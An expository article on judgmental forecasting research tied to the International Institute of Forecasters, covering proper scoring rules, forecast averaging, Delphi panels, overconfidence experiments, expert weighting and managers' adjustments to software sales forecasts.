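# Judgmental forecasting, Delphi and expert elicitation in the work of the International Institute of Forecasters

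## The institute, and how forecasts are scored and averaged

In judgmental forecasting, a person's opinion supplies or alters the forecast. Examples include a sales manager raising the computer's figure for December because a competitor has closed, and a panel of engineers estimating when a technology will arrive. Organisations fall back on judgment when data are scarce or the past is a poor guide. Researchers have studied its accuracy and how to improve it for about half a century, and much of their work appeared in the journals of the International Institute of Forecasters (IIF), a learned society.

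### The institute and its journals

The International Institute of Forecasters' *Spyros Makridakis* (2020), a short interview with the institute's founder, dates it to 1979. Makridakis was then teaching at INSEAD, a business school in France, and had co-written a forecasting textbook for managers that was selling extremely well. An editor from its publisher, Wiley, took an interest in more books and perhaps a journal. Makridakis telephoned Scott Armstrong, Robert Carbone and Robert Fildes, and the four met in London and set up the institute. Its first symposium followed in Quebec City in 1981. (A press release, the International Institute of Forecasters' *46th International Symposium on Forecasting dates, venue and speakers announced* (2026), gives 1982 as the founding year, which is when the founders' first periodical, the *Journal of Forecasting*, began.)

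From early on, the founders checked forecasts against what happened, which was less common than one might expect. *Spyros Makridakis* (Fildes and Nikolopoulos, 2006), an interview for the institute's journal, describes Makridakis's first large comparison of statistical methods. Simple methods did as well as elaborate ones or better, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* rejected the paper because, according to Makridakis, the results made no sense to the reviewers.

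The institute now publishes two periodicals, both of which it describes as quarterly. The *International Journal of Forecasting* (IJF) carries research papers on methods, applications and evaluation, while *Foresight* offers non-technical discussion for practitioners. The IJF dates from 1985, and Spyros Makridakis's curriculum vitae (*Spyros Makridakis*, University of Nicosia, 2025) lists him as founding editor-in-chief from that year. *Foresight* began in June 2005, and its first issue included advice on when to adjust a statistical forecast by hand, according to the institute's index. Pinson, a later editor-in-chief of the IJF, lists "judgmental/psychological aspects of forecasting" as one of 23 topics in a description of the IJF (*International Journal of Forecasting*).

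In *Judgmental forecasting*, Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) reviewed 25 years of research and more than 200 studies for the IJF. They described how researchers who once thought judgment "the enemy of accuracy" had come to treat it as an indispensable part of forecasting. They found that judgment can significantly improve accuracy but is open to many biases, and that most of the research tried to keep the improvement while limiting the biases.

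The journal's latest special issue on the subject has 21 papers and follows earlier ones in 2007, 2013 and 2017. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, call judgment a "double-edged sword". People notice disruptions that no model has in its data, but they also see patterns in noise, cling to the first figure they see, and give ranges that are too narrow. The papers' topics range from retail demand and election polls to a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, including AI.

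### Scoring a probability

Finding out whether judgment helps means measuring how accurate it is, which is hard to do from a single probability forecast. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast was not exactly wrong. Over many days, though, we can check the forecaster's calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It should rain on about 70% of the days to which the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain.

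In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who says 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A good measure must therefore reward telling wet days from dry ones as well as calibration. The most common such measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

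Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces this idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

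The Brier score passes this test, and the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which, multiplied out and regrouped, equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7 and 0.30 by saying 1. The extra 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 exaggeration. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 by saying 0.7 and 0.30 by saying 1, and would do best to claim certainty.

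The proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. A contest with a single prize for first place gives them a reason to gamble on extreme answers instead, whatever the scoring rule. The proof also assumes that the outcome becomes known, and nobody can yet compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2060.

Waghmare and Ziegel also describe how to split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events from non-events), plus uncertainty (how hard the questions were to begin with). In an invented example, 40 of 100 questions resolve yes.

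- Anna says 40% to everything. Her calibration is perfect and her discrimination is nil, so her score is the uncertainty alone, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- Ben sorts the questions into two piles of 50, says 20% to one and 60% to the other, and is right about both rates. His discrimination is worth 0.04, and his score is 0.20.
- Carl sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 0% and 90%. He has the same discrimination, pays 0.065 for miscalibration, and scores 0.265.

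Carl knows more than Anna but scores worse because he is overconfident. Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for one's actual accuracy, and laboratory studies find a good deal of it.

The uncertainty term is also why raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. On the public site Good Judgment Open, users pick their own questions and can get a better Brier score by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of that site's users, therefore compared each score with the other scores on the same question.

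The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is also strictly proper. The expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope is zero only at p = q. The two rules diverge at small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an accident a chance of 1 in 100, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and the accident happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of zero would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

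Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, met this problem with events whose true probability was about 0.001. They explain that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends on relative ones. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero therefore beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this disqualifies the score. In Jewson's example, an event has a true chance of 1 in 10, and one forecaster says zero while another says 1 in 4. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the forecaster who called the event impossible wins.

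Jewson wants meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. That seems too strong, since the Brier and logarithmic scores seldom disagree by much for questions with chances between, say, 10% and 90%, and the logarithmic score's infinite penalty lets one careless answer outweigh years of good ones. Jewson's objection is serious for rare disasters. Serafini and colleagues are more moderate, arguing that the choice should depend on the application and that the logarithmic score may be better where false certainty could lead to deaths. A smaller difference, according to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), is that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic score favours the less certain one, while the Brier score treats them alike.

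Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another public forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* reports that answers of exactly 0 or 1 were "not uncommon" on Good Judgment Open, so anyone who applied the logarithmic score there would first have to move those answers slightly away from 0 or 1 by some arbitrary amount. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper scoring rules may rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however many questions they answer, so the choice of rule can change who wins.

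### Why averaging helps

Combining forecasts means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by averaging. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, begin their history of the practice in 1906, when Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close. Most of this effect follows from the algebra of averaging rather than from some wisdom that crowds have and their members lack.

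Call the truth y, the individual forecasts x₁, x₂ and so on, and their mean m. Each forecaster's error splits into two pieces, the distance from the forecast to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y).

Square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term is 2(m − y) times the average of (xᵢ − m), and that average is zero because m is the mean. What remains, after a change of sides, is

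(m − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a line-by-line proof that also covers weighted averages, and Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, write out the identity for combinations of statistical forecasts. The identity also holds for probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error. If three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90% and it happens, their Brier scores average 0.117, while their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

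Two small panels show how the spread of forecasts affects the accuracy of their average. Suppose the true value is 100. The first panel forecasts 90, 104 and 118. The squared errors are 100, 16 and 324, which average 146.7. The mean forecast is 104, with a squared error of 16. The second panel forecasts 110, 112 and 114. The squared errors are 100, 144 and 196, which also average 146.7, but the mean forecast is 112, with a squared error of 144. The members of the two panels are equally accurate on average. In the first panel, one forecast is too low and two are too high, so the errors largely cancel when averaged. In the second, everyone is too high by about 12, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share.

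To someone who did not yet know the truth, the second panel would look better, because its answers agree to within four units while the first panel's vary widely. A panel's spread is visible in advance, but its shared error shows only once the outcome is known. Close agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless there is some reason to think they reached their answers separately.

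People have read too much into the identity. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that it guarantees only that the squared error of the average is never greater than the average squared error of the members. The best member may still beat the average, as the forecaster who said 110 does in the second panel. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) attacks the claim, which it attributes to the social scientist Scott Page, that a very diverse crowd must have a small error. Diversity doesn't guarantee a small error because the two terms on the right of the identity, the average squared error and the spread, move together. If a wild guess of 190 replaces the 118 in the first panel, the spread grows fifteenfold, but the average squared error grows even more in absolute terms, and the squared error of the mean rises from 16 to 784. Diversity helps when it comes from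 forecasters of similar skill who make different mistakes.

A bigger panel helps less when its members share more of their error. Suppose all forecasters are right on average, with errors of the same typical size, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then r + (1 − r)/n times that of a single forecaster. Averaging ten forecasts cuts it to a tenth if r = 0 but only to 0.55 if r = 0.5, when no number of forecasters could bring it below a half. Wang and colleagues say that forecasts on opposite sides of the truth are ideal but rare in practice, because forecasters usually work from overlapping information with similar methods.

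In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of combined forecasts from AI systems. They gave five language models 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and tried every permitted way of dividing a team's five forecasts among them. They used a form of the logarithmic score. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a similar decomposition applies to this score. The best team never consisted of a single model. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, yet leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a coin-flip forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues note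 that, with one tournament and no error bars, the order of the models is more certain than the sizes of the gaps between them. They also confined every combined forecast to between 5% and 95%, which keeps the logarithmic score finite but means the result does not show how well the teams forecast rare events.

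## Laboratory experiments on overconfidence and the Delphi method

Many forecasts give a range instead of a single number. A 90% prediction interval for next month's sales is a range that, in the forecaster's opinion, has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Over many such forecasts, about nine ranges in ten should contain the true figure, but in most laboratory studies far fewer do. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported a well-known early experiment in 1969, in which students gave 98% ranges for quantities they had to guess. Roughly six in ten of the ranges contained the right answer.

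O'Connor and Lawrence's *An examination of the accuracy of judgemental confidence intervals in time series forecasting* (1989) is the usual reference for time series, such as a shop's monthly sales. It compares the calibration of ranges given by people and by statistical methods. Fildes and colleagues cite it for their point that people's ranges are too narrow.

Another experiment, *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, suggests one reason. It used 350 MBA students and 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and how they were graphed. Compared with the ranges from a simple regression, the students' ranges responded strongly to the trend but too little to the randomness. Randomness should widen a range, because a series that jumps about is harder to predict than one that climbs steadily.

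Statistical methods also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* checked the ranges on 1,001 series from a large forecasting competition. About the right share of observations fell outside the ranges in the data used to fit the methods, but the share was much higher in later data for the great majority of series and methods. Such ranges are based on how the past varied, and the future often varies differently. A person whose ranges are as wide as a statistical method's may therefore still be overconfident.

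Feedback can reduce overconfidence, at least in the laboratory. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), an IJF experiment, forecasters began overconfident and improved significantly once they learned how they had done. They improved mostly by learning to judge how noisy each series was, which the MBA students had done badly, rather than by widening every range. Formal training may also help. Fildes and colleagues introduce Motahhar's paper in the latest special issue, on geopolitical forecasts, as a more positive contribution about using such training to reduce biases in calibration. Feedback is hard to supply outside the laboratory, though, especially for predictions of events decades away, because forecasters may retire before they learn any results.

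### How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method is meant to improve group judgment. It grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced repeated questioning with controlled feedback in 1953. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features: panellists answer anonymously, they answer several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the final result is a statistical summary, usually the median. Dalkey wanted to avoid the faults of committees, where the person who talks most sways the others, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Committee members also spend time on their own interests and feel pressure to conform.

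Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made the method famous. They approached about 150 people and got at least one completed questionnaire from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Panels returned an average of between 14 and 15 forms per round, so the medians are based on few people's answers. The science panel's rounds went as follows.

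1. Panellists listed inventions and discoveries that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer boiled the answers down to 49 items.
2. For each item, panellists divided their probability among a series of future periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, which cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.
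3. The panel learned that it broadly agreed on ten items, and anyone who differed strongly could object. Of the other 39, Gordon and Helmer sent back 17, some in new wording, and asked panellists with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
4. For the items still in dispute, the panel saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons, and gave dates again.

The table shows three items, the first two from the science panel and the last from the automation panel. Each cell gives the median year, with the quartiles in brackets.

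| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | a different question | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

For the question on hereditary defects, the interquartile range shrank from 51 years to 26 and then to 20. Before the last round, the panel read the dissenters' argument that treatment would have to reach the embryo, which is inaccessible in the womb, and so would have to wait for gestation outside the body. The median did not change. For repeated questions on four of the panels, the final interquartile range was typically about five eighths of the original.

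Some of this narrowing came from changes in the questions. The item on heredity changed from "chemical control over heredity" to the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting some hereditary defects. The panels' membership also changed. Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much the sharper wording had contributed, and they thought many of their questions, perhaps most, had been ambiguous.

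The machine-intelligence item changed the most. In round 2, the automation panel had to say when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead when a machine would "comprehend" standard IQ tests and score above 150. For the last round, they explained that comprehension meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They offered the item as an example of clearer wording producing agreement, which is fair, but the final question also described a much more modest achievement than the original.

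### Agreement and accuracy

The panel also became less accurate as it agreed more. In both 1990 and 2000, no machine could do what the item described. Between the last two rounds the median moved five years further from the truth, and the upper quartile moved from 2025 to 2000.

A panel's quartiles measure how much the panellists disagree, so they are not a prediction interval. Fifteen people can agree on a date even if each of them is very unsure of it. Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels, including the one on automation, for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen. On average, that year was about 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave the event an even chance. At that ratio, a panel that gave the IQ machine an even chance by 1990 would have been 90% confident of it by about 2011. That was also too early, so the panel was still overconfident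 on this item after four rounds of Delphi.

The accuracy of one forecast is weak evidence about the rest. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successes. The population panel did badly. It expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion when Bauman wrote. Bauman's test is lenient because a forecast passes if what it predicted now exists, whatever date the panel gave. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' forecasts lists automatic translating machines and a permanent moon base by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000.

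In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and called their results "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Sackman wanted institutions to drop the method until experiments had validated it. Gordon and Helmer had already admitted that feedback puts social pressure on panellists, though they thought it milder than the pressure in a meeting. Sackman was right to complain about vague questions and untested accuracy, but did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. An organisation that gives up Delphi will probably hold a meeting instead, which may produce worse forecasts even if Delphi's are poor.

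### What the experiments found

Experimenters can check the accuracy of estimates by using questions with known answers. In 1968 Dalkey ran ten experiments with 14 groups of students from the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions that could be checked in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. Dalkey also found that the average error in the first round rose with the spread of the answers. Wide disagreement was therefore a useful warning of error, although a group whose answers were close together could still be wrong.

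In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (IJF, 1999), the main review of such experiments, Rowe and Wright counted how often Delphi groups had been more accurate than the alternatives.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups (separate answers, averaged) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, meaning other ways of controlling how a group exchanges opinions.

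The first row is stronger evidence than the second. If neither method were better, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time, but at least 5 of 6 about 11% of the time. Counting wins also ignores the size of each gain, and it can make a method look better than it is if researchers are slower to publish its failures.

Delphi's advantage over a statistical group is harder to explain, because a statistical group already benefits from averaging, so the later rounds of a Delphi study must add something more. The usual explanation, the "theory of errors", is that panellists who know little move towards the group's answer when they see it, while those who know more keep their estimates, so the average shifts towards the estimates of the better informed.

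Suppose the true value is 100. Two well-informed panellists say 100 and 104, and three others say 130, 160 and 206. The mean is 140 and the median is 130. If the three who know less move halfway to the median and the other two keep their estimates, the mean falls to 129.4. If the two who know more move halfway and the others keep theirs, the mean rises to 145.6. Whether the mean improves therefore depends on who moves. The median stays at 130 in both cases because nobody crosses it. Where the median is the panel's final answer, as it was for Gordon and Helmer, feedback can improve it only if somebody moves past the old median, and a good argument seems more likely to cause that than seeing a number.

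Dalkey's data on students provide some support. How much the students changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from the group's median and also on how far they were from the truth. The students could see the median but not the truth, so the link with the truth suggests that knowledge affected who changed their answers.

In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, Rowe and Wright (1996) tested the explanation more directly. Their subjects forecast economic and political events under three conditions that differed in whether they got feedback and what kind. Rowe and Wright also measured the subjects' confidence, their expertise (self-rated and objective) and how much they wanted each outcome. Accuracy improved in all three conditions, including the one without feedback. Rowe and Wright concluded that the results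 generally supported the theory of errors, although similar improvements seemed to come from different processes.

The improvement without feedback makes it harder to credit Delphi's gains to feedback. People who answer again may do better because they have thought for longer, even without information from other panellists. If an experiment uses a Delphi panel's first round as its statistical group, part of the method's apparent advantage may come from the second try. A fair test would give both groups the same number of attempts.

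### Students and experts

The main objection to all this evidence, which Rowe and Wright raise in their own review, is that laboratory studies seldom run Delphi as RAND designed it. They differ in the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they get, among other things. Gordon and Helmer recruited specialists, let them propose the items and passed on dissenters' reasons, whereas Dalkey gave students questions from an almanac. Rowe and Wright argue that a Delphi closer to the ideal might do better than the laboratory versions. This is plausible because the theory of errors needs a panel in which some people know more than others, and students who are all guessing have little to learn from one another.

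But the objection also weakens the case for using Delphi on real problems. If laboratory groups are too unlike expert panels to show the method's full value, the 12 laboratory results in Delphi's favour are also weak evidence that it works with experts. Experts may have read the same papers and share the same error. Feedback cannot remove that error and may make them more confident in it. The IJF published the review with commentaries by Ayton, Ferrell and Stewart. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999) notes that there were few validation studies and that these often failed to describe the relevant conditions, so it was hard to tell which parts of the procedure made forecasts more accurate.

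Individual experiments don't settle the matter either. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* used real work groups and real sales forecasts, which answers part of the objection. Delphi and three other group techniques did better than averaging the members' biased individual forecasts. Delphi's first round produced some of the largest improvements, which gives little reason to run several rounds. Picking the member whose forecast seemed most accurate worked about as well.

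Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* reports a laboratory experiment with 227 participants and 11 groups for each method. Across ten factual questions, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi did better than face-to-face meetings on two questions and equally well on eight. Prediction markets, in which participants trade contracts whose prices serve as forecasts, did worse than the meetings on three questions and better on none. However, the task did not involve knowledge spread among group members, so the groups had little to gain from exchanging information.

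Researchers have since moved from comparing whole methods to studying when people change their minds for the better. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that people are most likely to change their opinions appropriately after deliberation in a mixed group that protects minority opinion. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, studied the effects of group size and diversity of opinion without assembling real groups, which made the conditions easier to control. People were more likely to change their forecasts with small and large groups than with medium-sized ones. Group size did not affect how much their revisions improved the forecasts, though averaging across a larger panel may still reduce error more.

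The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Anca Hanea and co-authors described in the IJF in 2017, brings back discussion between panellists. Panellists first look into the question and answer it alone, then see one another's answers and discuss the differences. Each then gives a second answer in private, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Hanea and co-authors used geopolitical questions whose outcomes became known fairly soon, so they could score the panellists and consider giving more weight to those with better records. Bolger and colleagues mention such weighting as an option in Delphi too, though most Delphi studies weight everyone equally. Dalkey's results are a reason to be wary of the discussion, but the private second answer offers some protection, since a panellist who lost the argument to a louder colleague can still give the number they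 believe.

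## Field records of combined and adjusted forecasts

Field records are forecasts that people made in the course of their work and that researchers later compared with the outcomes. They avoid the complaint that laboratory subjects are students with nothing at stake, but the researcher has no control over who forecast what, or why. The records are especially large for averaging several forecasts and for changing a computer's forecast by hand.

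### The plain average

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed twenty years of research for the IJF, with a bibliography of more than 200 items. The results were "virtually unanimous" that combining makes forecasts more accurate, in fields as different as rainfall, company earnings and livestock prices. Much of the gain comes from the first few forecasters. One study in the review recommended 6 to 20, while another got most of its improvement from the first two or three. This is unsurprising, since if any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three forecasters already achieve two thirds of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited number could.

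The plain average gives every forecaster equal weight, regardless of skill, and Clemen reports that it came first or nearly first in many studies. In the competition on 1,001 series that Makridakis organised, it beat the more elaborate of the two combinations tried. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested a range of weighting methods on forecasts of US national output from four econometric models, and the plain average was among the better ones. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (2020) still describes it as often hard to beat.

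Clemen left the explanation open but mentioned the suggestion that estimated weights are unstable. A small example shows how this could happen. Two forecasters are right on average and make independent errors, with an expected squared error of 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combination is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)².

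The best choice is w = 0.6, which gives 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so even perfect knowledge of the forecasters' skill would reduce the squared error by only 4%. In practice somebody has to estimate the weights from past errors. With ten normally distributed past errors for each forecaster, the estimates vary so much that the expected squared error is about 0.65, which is worse than with equal weights. Matching equal weights takes more than 20 past errors for each forecaster. The weights for a panel of ten are harder still to estimate, because they depend on ten error sizes and 45 correlations. Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and later work on the 1,001 series had the same result.

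The example also shows that weighting should help when forecasters differ greatly in accuracy. If the second forecaster's expected squared error is 9 instead of 1.5, equal weights give 2.5 and the best weights give 0.9. Even badly estimated weights would then usually beat the plain average. The value of weighting in practice therefore depends on how much real forecasters differ and how long a record there is to judge them by.

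Combining judgmental with statistical forecasts can reduce error more than combining forecasts of the same kind. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and recalculated some of the results. In one study, of the earnings of 96 firms over eight years, combining two groups of analysts reduced the average percentage error by 0.6%, and combining two statistical methods reduced it by 2.1%. Combining judgmental with statistical forecasts reduced it by 5.2%, presumably because judgment and formulas produce different errors. Armstrong and Collopy recommend equal weights as the benchmark and warn against letting forecasters choose the weights as they go, since people tend to give too much weight to their own opinion.

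### Weighting by skill

Roger Cooke has long argued that experts differ enough to make weighting them worthwhile. In the IJF paper *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 professional studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. The experts gave a median and a 90% range for each quantity. Cooke's method scores them on statistical accuracy, in effect the calibration of their ranges, and on informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts who do well on both get more weight, and some experts get none.

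About three quarters of the experts had such poor statistical accuracy that a conventional test would reject their stated ranges. To check whether the experts differed only by luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no lasting skill. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20. They estimate that luck might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

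The fairest test of skill weights uses some questions to set the weights and others to score the forecasts. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting experts by skill beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in five million tries. The skill-weighted forecasts scored better because their ranges were narrower, although they were slightly less statistically accurate.

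This is strong evidence that weighting can work on small panels, but the concern about instability in Clemen's paper still applies. In one study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts could each get anything from none to all of the weight, depending on which 13 questions were used to set it. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

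Part of the method's advantage comes from how it combines experts' opinions, not from the experts' skill. Most people who average experts' opinions average their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues prefer to average the probabilities that experts give to each possible value, and then take the median of the combined distribution. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the combined distributions, weighted or not, were close to 200. Cooke (2026) also warns, in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, that experts make enormous errors so often that the average of their guesses may never converge, however many experts one asks.

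Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with skill weights. The second ratio means that the error fell by about 39%, although Cooke and colleagues call it a 65% improvement. Most of the 39% reduction comes from combining distributions, which cuts the error by about 32% even with equal weights. These comparisons used the same questions to set the skill weights and to test them, which may overstate the benefit of weighting. An organisation that can't find good test questions would still gain a lot by asking its experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions with equal weights.

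A cruder approach, possible with a long record, is to keep the best forecasters and drop everyone else. Fildes and colleagues report that Atanasov and co-authors, in the IJF's latest special issue on judgment, found that small, elite crowds outperform larger ones. *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post about the paper on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the study's design. The data covered 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US intelligence forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Atanasov and co-authors picked the most accurate 2% of participants in one year and measured their accuracy in later years. These elites, whom the project called superforecasters, had Brier scores roughly 14% to 18% better than the full crowd's. It made little difference whether a prediction market or a poll had identified them.

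The elites had to perform well again on new questions, so luck in the first year cannot explain the result. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, have a financial interest in the finding because they founded a company that sells forecasts, as a reader noted in a comment on the post. The result depends on having hundreds of candidates and plenty of questions that resolve within a year. It doesn't contradict Clemen's result, because most of the studies in his review combined a handful of forecasts that were already fairly good, and an organisation with five forecasters cannot select the top 2%.

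### Changing the computer's forecast

In many companies, software forecasts next month's sales of every product from past sales, and staff then change some of the figures. These changes are called judgmental adjustments. They make sense when staff have information that the software lacks, such as the date of a sales promotion.

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, published in *Foresight*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) described forecasting at four companies based in Britain: a food producer, a drug company, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes to the forecasts. The drug company held 17 such meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

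Fildes and Goodwin report that staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. This is close to the rate at the three manufacturers, but the overall rate was only 19% because most of the data came from the retailer, which adjusted far fewer of its forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, gives rates of 61% to 92% for the manufacturers and 8% to 14% for the retailer.

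Excluding the retailer, adjustment reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. In the working paper's figures for the three manufacturers, this modest gain is the net result of a large gain and a large loss.

| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Mean error, before and after | 29.1%, 39.6% | 46.9%, 26.6% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2%, 17.6% | 20.7%, 15.7% |
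| Wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |

Upward changes raised the mean error by 10.5 points and downward changes lowered it by 20.3 points, for an average gain of 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward changes would have raised the gain to over 20 points, but that figure seems to count only the forecasts that staff lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain would have been about 9 points instead of 3.6.

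The medians show a milder pattern, in which upward changes usually helped a little but a minority did great damage. Percentage errors are also asymmetric. If actual sales are 100, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by 200% or 500%. Extreme over-forecasts therefore raise the mean error more than extreme under-forecasts, and part of the contrast between the two columns comes from the choice of measure.

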